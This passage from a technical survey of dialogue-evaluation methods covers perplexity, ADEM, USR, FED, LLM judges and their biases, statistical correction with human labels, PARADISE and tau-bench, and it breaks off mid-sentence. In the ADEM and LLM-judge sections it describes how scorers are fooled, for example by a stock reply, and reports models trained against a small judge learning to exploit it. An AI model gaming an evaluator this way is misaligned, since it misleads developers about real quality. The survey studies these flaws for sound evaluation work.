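The workers rated replies to 1,477 fixed conversation openings and also held about 100 free conversations with each chatbot. On the fixed openings, perplexity explained 93% of the variance in sensibleness between versions and 94% of the variance in specificity. Results from the free conversations were similar. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and averaged 72% across the two qualities, while people averaged 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lowering perplexity further might be enough to reach the human level, although they didn't know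 whether the trend would continue.

These versions were similar, however, because they all learned from the same data and used the same decoding method. Decoding is how a program turns a model's probabilities into a reply. Meena drew 20 candidate replies at random and used the most probable one. When the researchers instead used beam search, which looks for the most probable reply more directly, the same model answered "Why do you like the ocean?" with lines like "I don't like the ocean. I love it," although its perplexity was still 10.2. Tuned decoding and a filter on the replies later raised Meena's average from 72% to 79%. Perplexity can't measure that kind of improvement either, because it depends only on the model's predictions.

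Mehri and Eskenazi ran one model with four decoding settings, and human raters gave the four sets of replies average scores between 2.29 and 2.76 out of 5. The model's perplexity is the same under all four settings, so it can't predict the differences in ratings.

Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their study because it doesn't score individual replies and doesn't apply to systems that retrieve ready-made ones. Outsiders also can't calculate it when a developer keeps a system's probabilities private. So the Meena result is good evidence that better prediction improves a chatbot when everything else stays the same, but it doesn't provide a way to compare chatbots from different developers.

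### ADEM and how to fool it

If fixed formulas don't match human ratings, a natural idea is to train a model to predict the ratings. Lowe and colleagues did this with ADEM, short for automatic dialogue evaluation model. They trained it on 2,872 of their rated replies, which came from three dialogue models and from people. ADEM turns the conversation so far, the reference and the reply into vectors c, r and x, and combines them:

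score = (c·Mx + r·Nx − α) / β

Training adjusts the matrices M and N to bring the scores as close as possible to the human ones, and α and β keep the result roughly between 1 and 5. The first term is higher when the reply fits the conversation, and the second is higher when it resembles the reference.

ADEM's scores correlated at 0.43 with human ratings on replies it had not seen, compared with 0.06 for BLEU-4 and 0.10 for ROUGE. But a developer would use ADEM on a new system, so Lowe and colleagues also trained it without each of the four sources of replies in turn and tested it on the omitted source. The correlation averaged 0.15, and for one retrieval model it was only 0.03. Some of this drop may have occurred because replies from a single source vary less in quality, but a correlation of 0.15 is still too low to be of much use.

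Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, then tried to break it. They took Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average, altered them in various ways and looked at the scores:

| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Words in random order | 2.73 |
| Previous conversation repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 |

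ADEM scored the stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" higher than the original in 87% of cases. Sai and colleagues also searched 470,000 tweets for replies that ADEM would score highly in a given conversation. People gave 250 of the highest-scoring replies an average rating of 1.9 out of 5.

Sai and colleagues emphasise that ADEM's scores cluster tightly around 2.75, and blame the multiplication in the formula. Lowe and colleagues had noticed the same tendency and thought the training objective caused it, since it heavily penalises extreme guesses. The clustering matters less than it seems, because scores in a narrow range can still rank replies correctly. The reversed sentences are a more serious problem. ADEM had learned which words tend to go with good ratings on Twitter, which was enough for a fair correlation on ordinary replies without any check that they were sentences. A developer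 who trained a chatbot to maximise ADEM's score could end up with one that replies "fantastic! how are you?" to every message.

### RUBER, USR and FED

Human ratings are expensive, so other researchers tried to train scorers without them. *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) combines two scores. One compares the reply with a reference reply using word vectors. The other comes from a neural network that takes only the user's message and the reply as input. The researchers trained this network on about 1.4 million exchanges from a Chinese forum to score a message's real reply higher than a random one by a set margin.

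Nine volunteers rated replies from two dialogue systems as good, borderline or bad. The average of RUBER's two scores correlated with their ratings at 0.49 and 0.45 for the two systems. The raters' average correlation with each other was 0.50 for one system and 0.47 for the other, so RUBER's score matched the ratings about as well as the raters matched each other, though agreement among the raters was fairly low.

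The weakness of training on random replies is that a network can do well by checking whether the reply is on topic, since a random line is usually about the wrong subject. Such a network would probably accept "There is a train to Boston," which is on topic.

USR, by Mehri and Eskenazi, scores replies without a reference reply and splits quality into parts. For fluency, it hides each word of the reply in turn and uses a language model called RoBERTa to estimate how likely that word was. For relevance, a version of RoBERTa estimates the probability that the reply is the real one rather than a random substitute, given the conversation or a fact that the speaker was supposed to use. A regression fitted to human ratings then combines the parts into an overall score, so Mehri and Eskenazi's description of USR as unsupervised is true only of the parts.

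USR's correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.47 on PersonaChat, where speakers play an assigned character. The best word-overlap score had correlations of 0.34 and 0.25. USR was less consistent with ratings of individual qualities. On PersonaChat, its overall score had a correlation of only 0.02 with how interesting people found the replies.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced FED, a metric that needs no training of its own. Mehri and Eskenazi wrote follow-up lines that a listener might say next, such as "That is really interesting!", and calculated how likely DialoGPT was to produce each one after the system's reply. A high probability for that line is taken as evidence that the reply was interesting. The train dialogue shows why follow-ups are useful, since the user's "No, Austin"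 is the clearest sign that something has gone wrong. But FED's scores depend on DialoGPT's probabilities, which may not suit other kinds of conversation because DialoGPT was trained on Reddit.

Mehri and Eskenazi also collected ratings of 124 conversations in which people had talked to Meena, to an older chatbot called Mitsuku or to another person. Five workers rated three replies from each conversation and then the whole conversation. Meena's individual replies averaged 4.19 out of 5, against 3.85 for the human ones, but its whole conversations averaged 4.11, against 4.60 for people. Even a scorer that perfectly matched the ratings of single replies would therefore have ranked Meena above people, contrary to the ratings of whole conversations.

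### One score, ten datasets

Each of these teams reported success on its own data. To see how well the results held up on other data, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, ran 23 automatic scores on 10 datasets of human ratings. The table shows some of their Spearman correlations for single replies. GRADE, another trained scorer, tracks how the topic moves from turn to turn. The last column gives results for the collection of Meena, Mitsuku and human conversations, which has no references.

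| Score | Topical-Chat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Twitter | FED data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 | – |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 | – |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | – |
| RUBER | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.09 | – |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| FED | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

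USR was the best of the 23 metrics on Topical-Chat, the dataset its creators had used to develop it, and GRADE was the best on ConvAI2, where its creators had collected their own ratings. On DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, USR was close to useless. FED's row slightly understates its performance, because Yeh and colleagues averaged its scores for separate qualities, and it did better on whole conversations.

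There are several reasons why a score can do well on one dataset and badly on another:

- The scorer learned from similar conversations. Yeh and colleagues used a version of USR that had trained on Topical-Chat.
- Its designers tuned it on that dataset, perhaps without meaning to. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) suspected that this was common.
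- The replies come from weaker or stronger systems. Word overlap did surprisingly well on Twitter and Topical-Chat, where the replies came from relatively simple models. It can spot a reply full of irrelevant words, but not a fluent one that misses the point.
- The conversations are longer. The context averaged 23 words in ConvAI2 and 87 in the FED data, and many scorers got worse as it grew.
- The ratings measure different constructs. GRADE and USR tracked "coherence" well on one dataset and poorly on another, and Yeh and colleagues suspect that the two teams had defined the word differently.

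Scorers for whole conversations had the same problem. DynaEval, the best of them on the FED data, had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings there but only 0.10 on 2,200 conversations from a competition.

A plain average of all the scores did better than most individual scores on several datasets, with 0.47 on Topical-Chat and 0.56 on ConvAI2, but it reached only 0.15 on DailyDialog. Another precaution is to test scorers on hidden data. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes a competition that year in which entrants were given 14 datasets to work with and their scorers were judged on five others.

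### From single replies to whole systems

Developers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, and a scorer that correlates well with raters across replies can still get this wrong. In an invented example, raters give three replies from system A scores of 2, 3 and 4, and three from system B scores of 1, 2 and 3. A scorer matches these ratings except that it adds 1.5 points to each of B's replies because they are longer. Its Pearson correlation with the raters over the six replies is 0.66, higher than anything in the table above. But its average score is 3.5 for B and 3 for A, so it ranks B higher when the raters ranked A higher.

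A scorer can also give poor scores to individual replies but get the averages right. If its errors are large but favour neither system, they mostly cancel out over hundreds of replies. Yeh and colleagues found both patterns in the Twitter data, which covers 11 systems. BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, had a correlation of 0.34 over replies, among the highest, but only 0.27 over systems. GRADE had a correlation of 0.12 over replies and 0.61 over systems.

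Most of the high system-level correlations come from tests of very few systems. USR ranked systems perfectly in its creators' tests, but these covered only five systems on Topical-Chat and four on PersonaChat, counting human writers as a system. ADEM's correlation of 0.95 also came from four systems. A scorer that ranked four systems at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order exactly right, and Yeh and colleagues tested 23 scorers, so one could do so by luck. Two of their datasets had only two systems, so the only possible correlations were 1 and −1. USR got −1 on one and 1 on the other.

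*How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) avoided this problem by training 1,750 systems. It found that automatic scores correlated less closely with human judgement among the top systems than among all of them.

 That is a problem for developers, because a choice between two good systems is usually the one they need help with.

### What developers still use

Perplexity is still a standard measure while training language models, because training works by directly reducing it. It works well for comparing versions of one model that share a vocabulary and test text, like the versions of Meena.

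BLEU and ROUGE remain common in translation and summarisation. Liu and colleagues suggested that BLEU might work better in dialogue when a system has already decided what to say and only has to phrase it, because there are fewer good replies. They didn't test this. Even then, someone would have to check the facts separately, since a reply that names the wrong city can still match 12 of 14 words.

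ADEM, RUBER, USR and FED now appear mainly as baselines for newer scorers. Mehri and Eskenazi recommended using USR alongside human evaluation to choose settings during development, but advised against using it to claim that one system is better than another. They were also concerned about using USR to score replies from systems too similar to the models inside it. This is a bigger concern now that developers often use one language model to score another.

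## Can a language model judge a conversation?

An LLM judge is a large language model that an evaluator prompts to rate or compare conversations. Unlike the trained scorers, it needs no human ratings to learn from, and the evaluator can change what it measures by rewriting a few sentences of the prompt. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use such judges to score training data, compare versions of a model and decide whether a version is ready for release. A judge with a consistent fault can therefore affect how a model behaves as well as how it scores.

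### Building a judge

A judge's prompt has up to four parts:

1. The rubric names the qualities to judge, defines each in a line or two and gives the scale.
2. The conversation follows, or two conversations if the judge has to choose between them.
3. The evaluator may ask the model to reason before it answers.
4. The last part fixes the form of the answer, such as a score for each quality or a choice between A and B.

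Here is a short invented rubric for the train dialogue in which the system first offers Boston. The second column shows how a careful reader would answer.

| Question in the rubric | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does every system turn fit what the user has said? (yes or no) | No, the first one offers Boston |
| If the system made a mistake, did it correct it? (yes or no) | Yes, in its second turn |
| Did the system book the right train? (yes, no or can't tell) | Can't tell |
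| How good is the conversation overall? (1 to 5) | Perhaps 4 |

The third question needs a "can't tell" option because the transcript doesn't include the booking record, and the judge would otherwise have to guess.

LLM-Eval, an early design from 2023, uses a single prompt to get scores on several qualities. G-Eval, from the same year, has the model write its own evaluation steps first, then samples many answers and averages them. Averaging helps because a judge can score the same conversation differently on different runs. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso used 20 samples when they retested G-Eval in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024).

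With open models, evaluators can avoid sampling by reading the model's probabilities directly. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues asked these models yes-or-no questions and computed the score as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

### How well recent judges agree with people

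*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) tested 12 judges on 600 conversations in six languages, in which language models played both the user and the chatbot. Annotators trained in linguistics marked eight kinds of problem in the chatbot's replies and rated its overall performance from 1 to 5. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, had a Spearman correlation of 0.475 with the annotators' overall ratings, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3, had 0.28.

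The judges recognised problem-free conversations about as well as people did, but they were much worse at finding most kinds of problem. The researchers measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of real problems a judge finds with the share of its reported problems that are real, and equals 1 for a perfect judge. Even the best judges scored below 0.4 on lack of empathy and lack of common sense, largely because they missed many cases. They came close to human performance on factual errors and repetition.

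The true gap could be larger, because GPT-4.1 had flagged many of the conversations in advance, so problems that language models can't detect are probably underrepresented. It could also be smaller, because the simulated users seldom complained about bad replies, and complaints from real users would have helped the judges notice them.

*MEDAL*'s result on empathy also conflicts with *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which had GPT-4o rate emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues. GPT-4o's agreement with three trained annotators was strongest on empathy and respectful tone. The tasks may explain the difference, since rating how much empathy a chatbot shows in an emotional conversation is probably easier than noticing when it fails to show empathy in a casual conversation that calls for it.

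Tang and colleagues tested judges without human ratings, by planting errors. For each test item, GPT-5.5 wrote two conversations based on the same documents and put a single flaw in one turn of one of them. A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. After removing items that were uninformative or probably mislabelled, the researchers had 652 pairs and results from 21 judges. They rated judges and pairs on a common scale:

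chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

The hardest flaw to catch was a missing clarification, where the assistant confidently answers an ambiguous question instead of asking what the user meant. Disorganised answers were the next hardest, and fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest. For two of these flaws, the table applies the formula to a pair of median difficulty.

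| Judge | Rating | Missing clarification (1525) | Fabricated answer (849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

The choice of model matters a great deal, and a judge that reliably catches invented facts may still miss half the cases where the assistant should have asked a question. Tang and colleagues also rewrote the prompt for Opus 4.7 in four ways, adding hints, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning. None of these prompts made it perform as well as the older Opus 4.6, and the researchers advise changing the judge rather than the prompt. However, when they checked 120 pairs by hand, they found that 17 were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

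Most benchmark builders run a simpler check, comparing their judge with a small set of human labels. *ToolTurns* (2026) did this for assistants that use software tools, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) for coding assistants, and *MSI-Bench* (2026) for voice assistants in conversations with several speakers. The kappas for dialogue quality, naturalness and coherence give larger disagreements more weight.

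| Benchmark | What the judge assessed | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| *ToolTurns* | Task success | 0.68 |
| *ToolTurns* | Five aspects of dialogue quality | 0.53 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Naturalness | 0.70 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Coherence | 0.51 |
| *MSI-Bench* | Specific pass-or-fail criteria | 0.63 |

Coherence is harder to judge, partly because the judge must follow the logic of the whole dialogue. But moderate agreement with people on single dialogues can be enough for comparing systems. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* still ranked systems the way people did 84.3% of the time.

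The *MSI-Bench* judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other (0.56). But the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before they labelled each response, which may have pulled them towards its verdict and inflated the agreement. Judges can also look better than they are when researchers combine several people's ratings into one label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often made judges appear to match or surpass people on items where the raters disagreed. Its data were code summaries and commit messages, but the same could easily happen with dialogue ratings, since a pooled label is less noisy than one person's.

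*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports lower agreement between language-model judges and people. Professional writers scripted whole conversations, language models wrote alternative replies at each turn, and five people compared each alternative with the writer's own line. The judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.23 to 0.40 for content and 0.15 to 0.35 for style. A simple measure of similarity between the alternative and the writer's line did better, at 0.58 for content and 0.41 for style.

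This comparison is unfair to the judges because the people rated how closely a reply resembled the writer's, while the judges scored replies without a reference. The judges did best where people agreed with each other. A judge using a five-point scale matched the most common human score 63% of the time when all five annotators agreed, but only 34% of the time when no more than two did.

Asking the judge for an explanation did not reliably help either. It lowered one judge's correlation on content from 0.40 to 0.23 and barely changed another's. In *MEDAL*, models trained to reason at length generally did better than their ordinary counterparts, though not among OpenAI's models.

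### Why the first results looked better

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for chat assistants that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. *SIT-Eval* (2026) summarises their work as showing that GPT-4's judgements aligned well with the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, but that GPT-4 also favoured long replies and replies it had written itself.

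Zhang and colleagues then compared 30 models as judges on 12 dialogue datasets, and also tested GPT-4. GPT-4's overall scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.677 with human ratings of single replies and 0.744 with human ratings of whole conversations. The second figure comes from only about 125 conversations, the same Meena, Mitsuku and human ones on which the best trained scorer had reached 0.55. The other five whole-conversation datasets had no human ratings for the qualities in question, so the researchers filled the gaps with GPT-4's own labels, which they left out when they tested GPT-4.

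Zhang and colleagues also deliberately damaged good dialogues and checked whether the judges' scores fell by more than a set amount. ChatGPT's coherence score fell by that much in 73% of cases when they replaced an utterance. When they made a speaker contradict an earlier statement, its engagement score did so in only 7.5%. The second test is somewhat harsh, since a contradiction doesn't necessarily make a dialogue less engaging.

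The older datasets also made judging easier because many of their replies came from weak chatbots, whose mistakes were obvious. Mendonça and colleagues showed this in a 2024 study of 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Three annotators found no fluency problems, so a judge could no longer do well by spotting bad grammar. GPT-4's correlation with the annotators' overall ratings was about 0.38, whether the researchers used G-Eval, LLM-Eval or a short rubric of their own.

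### Four biases

A judge has a position bias if its choice depends on which conversation comes first. To test for this, an evaluator shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts how often the choice changes. In one part of *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same dialogue both times, and treated everything else as a tie. A judge that always chose the first option would then produce only ties. This method doubles the number of judgments, and it can turn a weak but real preference into a tie. Tang and colleagues instead put the options in random order, which requires fewer judgments, but position bias then still adds noise.

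Length bias is a preference for longer replies whether or not they are better. An evaluator can test for it by padding a reply with sentences that repeat what it already says, which shouldn't raise its score. Agreement with human raters doesn't rule this bias out, because people sometimes favour longer replies too. Tang and colleagues controlled for length by requiring the flawed turn to be about as long as the others. With real systems, evaluators can compare replies of similar length, or at least report average length next to the scores.

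Self-preference means that a judge favours text from its own model. Tang and colleagues tested for it by changing the model that wrote the conversations. When the writer changed from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh among the 21 judges and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

The researchers call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in every pair, so neither judge could favour its own writing over another model's. It seems more likely that a model recognises a flaw more easily when it wrote the flaw itself. Either way, the remedy is to use a judge from a different developer than the systems under test. Evaluators can also combine several judges, which costs more.

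A lenient judge tends to pass work that people would fail. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) measured how often language models, when asked to write the user's next message, produced a genuine follow-up. The rate was 26.6% when the smallest version of GPT-5.4 judged the messages and 18.5% when the next larger version did. Human checks supported the stricter judge, which also agreed well with the full-size model, so a study that used only the smallest judge would have overstated the rate by almost half.

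A lenient judge also hides differences between systems. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity, the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails:

share passed = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good replies (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 70% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.7). A system with 50% good replies then scores 60%, and one with 90% good replies scores 84%. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24, and the better system scores lower than it should. Asking about specific behaviours may make the judge less lenient, because it leaves less room for a generous overall impression. *SIT-Eval*, which tests automated tutors, also tries its judge on dialogues with known outcomes before using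 it.

Any of these biases does more harm if developers train a system to maximise the judge's score. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that some models trained this way learned to exploit a small judge, much as a chatbot could have exploited ADEM.

### Feelings and timing

In the recent agreement studies above, all the human labels came from annotators who had not taken part in the conversations. At best, those studies show that a model judges a transcript as another outside reader would. Experts who read the coaching conversations agreed only weakly to moderately with the users themselves, and a model that matched those experts perfectly would agree with the users no better.

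A transcript contains some evidence of what the user felt, such as a correction or a complaint. But a user who gives up may stop typing, and so may one who is satisfied. A judge can guess which it was, and only the user's own report or later behaviour could confirm the guess.

No judge can detect a pause from a transcript that leaves it out. Adding timestamps would let a judge consider delays, but an ordinary program can measure them more reliably.

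### Correcting a judge with human labels

Evaluators don't have to choose between a cheap, biased judge and a small number of expensive human ratings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining them:

estimate = judge's mean on all dialogues + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled dialogues

Suppose a language model judge passes 80% of 5,000 dialogues. People label 200 dialogues from the same source and pass 72% of them, while the judge passes 82% of those 200. The judge's pass rate is 10 points too high on the labeled dialogues, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 0.80 + (0.72 − 0.82) = 0.70.

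The human labels alone would have given 0.72. The corrected figure is lower because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 dialogues happened to be slightly better than the rest.

The method is worthwhile only if the judge is fairly accurate on individual dialogues. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (human − judge) / number labelled + variance of the judge's scores / number of dialogues)

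Suppose the judge and the people disagree on 28 of the 200 labelled dialogues, with 24 passed only by the judge and 4 passed only by the people. The judge's average bias is then 10 points, and the margin of error is about 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 for the human labels alone. If they disagreed on 60, split 40 to 20, the average bias would still be 10 points, but the margin would grow to 7.5 and the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone.

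*PPI++* (2023) handles this by giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. In the example, the estimate becomes 0.72 + weight × (0.80 − 0.82). A useless judge gets a weight near 0, which leaves the human figure almost unchanged. With enough data, this method is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. It can be worse with very few labels, so the software from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 before it reports any result.

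The correction assumes that the labelled dialogues are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that under this assumption the estimate is right on average for any number of labels. Labelling only interesting or difficult dialogues would break the assumption, as would reusing last year's labels for a new system.

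Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate can be wrong when the labelled dialogues are better or worse than the rest. Suppose that 75% of the labelled dialogues are good but only 50% of the new ones are. Their judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, passes 75% of the labelled dialogues because its two kinds of error cancel out, so the correction is zero. It passes 60% of the new dialogues, and the corrected estimate stays at 60% even though only 50% are good.

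Their alternative estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the labels and solves the earlier equation for the true share:

true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50, which is correct. The method works only if the judge makes each kind of error equally often on both sets. If the new system writes longer replies and the judge rates long replies more highly, the estimate will be too high. When comparing several systems, it is safer to label some dialogues from each one.

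The alternative can also be less precise than human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and for all seven, simply using the same number of human labels would have given a more precise estimate. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to make the estimate more precise.

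## Does task success show that a conversation went well?

With task-oriented systems, evaluators can often check the outcome instead of asking for anyone's opinion. In the train dialogue, the booking record shows whether the system booked the right train, which the transcript can't show. The task success rate is the share of conversations that end with the right outcome. It doesn't measure the user's effort, so a conversation in which the user had to repeat "Austin" four times before getting the ticket would still count as a success.

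### PARADISE

In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two Italian train timetable systems that handled uncertainty differently. One asked callers to confirm what it had heard ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"). The other included its guess in the next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?"). The cautious system succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to say whether success or length mattered more.

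Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using satisfaction ratings to decide. Their method works as follows:

1. List the details that the user and the system have to exchange, such as the two cities and the departure time.
2. After the dialogues, compare the details they exchanged with the correct ones and compute kappa, treating the answer key as one coder and the dialogues as the other. A mistake that the speakers fix before the end doesn't lower kappa.
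3. Measure the costs, which are things that should be low, such as the number of turns or of utterances spent on repair.
4. Ask the users how satisfied they were.
5. Use regression to find the weights that best predict satisfaction from success and costs.

The result is a formula for performance:

performance = success weight × N(kappa) − sum of (cost weight × N(cost))

N converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its mean, so that seconds, turns and kappa are on the same scale.

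Suppose a developer has tested the train-booking system on many users and found these values, all invented:

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Turns | 6 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Corrections by the user | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The six-turn dialogue ends with the right booking, so its kappa is 1, one standard deviation above the mean. Its six turns and one correction are average, so its performance is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. A four-turn version that books Austin without a correction has the same kappa, but its turns and corrections are each one standard deviation below the mean, so it scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0.

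The hurried user who accepts the train to Boston also needs only four turns. The system gets the day right and the city wrong. If chance agreement is one sixth, kappa is (1/2 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) = 0.4. This kappa is two standard deviations below the mean, so performance is −1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.5, the lowest of the three.

This ranking depends on the weights. If the success weight were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the Boston dialogue would score 0.3 and the corrected one 0.1. A weight that low is quite possible if users fill in the survey before they look at their tickets.

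Walker and colleagues' illustration has a similar result. In their made-up data for 16 users, the regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances 0.78. The system with the lower average kappa (0.66 against 0.83) therefore scored higher overall, although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Success and repairs together explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction, but because the data were invented, that figure isn't evidence that the method works.

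### Predicting satisfaction for other systems and users

*Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE* (Walker, Kamm and Litman, 2000) provides better evidence, using 544 real dialogues with three spoken systems, one for email, one for voice dialling and messaging, and one for train timetables. Deriu and colleagues report the results as R², the share of the variance in satisfaction that the model explained.

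| Dialogues used to fit the weights | Dialogues used to test them | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all dialogues | The other 10% | 0.50 |
| Email | Train timetables | 0.55 |
| Email | Dialling and messaging | 0.36 |
| Novice users | Expert users of dialling and messaging | 0.04 |

An R² of 0.50 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which is high compared with those of BLEU and USR. The weights also worked fairly well on other systems but failed almost completely on expert users, perhaps because experts care about different things. Deriu and colleagues add that a 2008 study by Engelbrecht and colleagues found PARADISE weak at predicting individual users' ratings.

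PARADISE appeals to developers mainly because they can stop running surveys once they have the weights. But if a service's users become more experienced, its old weights may no longer predict their satisfaction, and without new surveys the developers wouldn't notice. Walker and colleagues warned in 1997 against applying one set of weights to other systems or tasks without further testing.

### Turns and repeated requests

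The simplest measure of effort is the number of turns, which a program can count. But extra turns can have good causes. If the system had asked "Austin, is that right?" before making an offer, the train dialogue would also have taken six turns, without any mistake. A user who asks about later trains also adds turns, and may be happy to do so.

Repeated requests are a more direct sign of wasted effort. The train dialogue has one ("No, Austin"). Counting them takes more work because a person or a language model has to decide which turns repeat something the user has already said.

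Walker and colleagues counted repair utterances, including the system's side of each correction. They labelled each utterance with the details it dealt with and, if there were several, divided its count among them. For example, "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening" corrects the city but also answers a question about the time, so it counts as half a repair. In their two sample dialogues, based on the Italian systems, the cautious system needed 23 utterances, 10 of which were repairs. The other system needed 10 utterances, including half a repair.

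The labels also let an evaluator count the utterances and repairs in a single part of the dialogue, such as the exchange that settles the departure city. But dialogues with more utterances often have more repairs too. In the invented data the correlation between the two was 0.91, so the number of utterances added almost nothing to the regression and was dropped. A small weight on the number of utterances therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users don't mind long conversations.

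### Interaction Quality

PARADISE usually gives one score per dialogue, which doesn't show when things went wrong. Interaction Quality, which Schmitt and Ultes set out in full in 2015, gives a score after every exchange. Several experts rate a recorded dialogue from 1 to 5 at each of these points, and the score is the median of their ratings. In the train dialogue, the rating would probably be low after the Boston offer and recover after "Sorry, Austin".

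A classifier then learns to predict these medians from information the system already records. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) used 52 automatic features to estimate quality at any point in an ongoing dialogue. A system could use such estimates during a call, for example to change its strategy when the score drops.

Deriu and colleagues report the results of the 2015 study, which used Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. On calls from real passengers, the predictions correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.78. Features from the speech recogniser alone reached 0.75, so the classifier was probably detecting mostly recognition trouble. A classifier for a text assistant would need other features, because a text assistant has no speech recogniser.

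In a laboratory, users also rated the system after each turn. Their ratings correlated at 0.66 with the experts'. A classifier trained on the experts' ratings predicted the users' ratings as well as one trained on the users' own; both correlations were 0.67. So for this system, expert ratings of each turn were a good substitute for user ratings. Experts and users of coaching chatbots agreed less well, perhaps because it's easier for an outsider to tell whether someone got their bus times than whether they got useful coaching.

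Deriu and colleagues also describe a 2010 study by Hara that used short sequences of dialogue acts, moves such as requesting or confirming, to predict user satisfaction. The predictions matched users' ratings, which had six categories, only 34.4% of the time, but predictions of task success were 94.7% accurate. The task success result is hard to interpret because accuracy can be high simply because most dialogues succeed. Still, the low accuracy for ratings suggests that knowing how the task went isn't enough to predict what the user thought of the conversation.

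### τ-bench

Many newer assistants can change bookings, issue refunds and cancel orders, so their mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. τ-bench, which the customer-service AI company Sierra launched in June 2024, tests assistants on such tasks for an invented airline and an invented online shop. Each test works as follows:

1. The assistant, usually called an agent in this work, gets a policy document and a set of tools. The policy might forbid changes to certain tickets. The tools are functions that look up or change records in a database.
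2. A language model plays the customer, following a scenario that the agent can't see.
3. The two of them converse, and the agent uses its tools when it chooses.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced.

In some tasks, the agent must also give the customer certain information. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which uses the later τ²-bench, reports the database check and the communication check separately for the airline and the shop, and an agent has to pass both checks.

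A τ-bench test of the train dialogue would check for a Friday booking to Austin. The four-turn and six-turn versions would both pass, and the Boston version would fail however polite it was. The test wouldn't penalise the system for its mistaken offer or for making the user repeat the city.

Language models can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so τ-bench also has a measure of consistency. pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is

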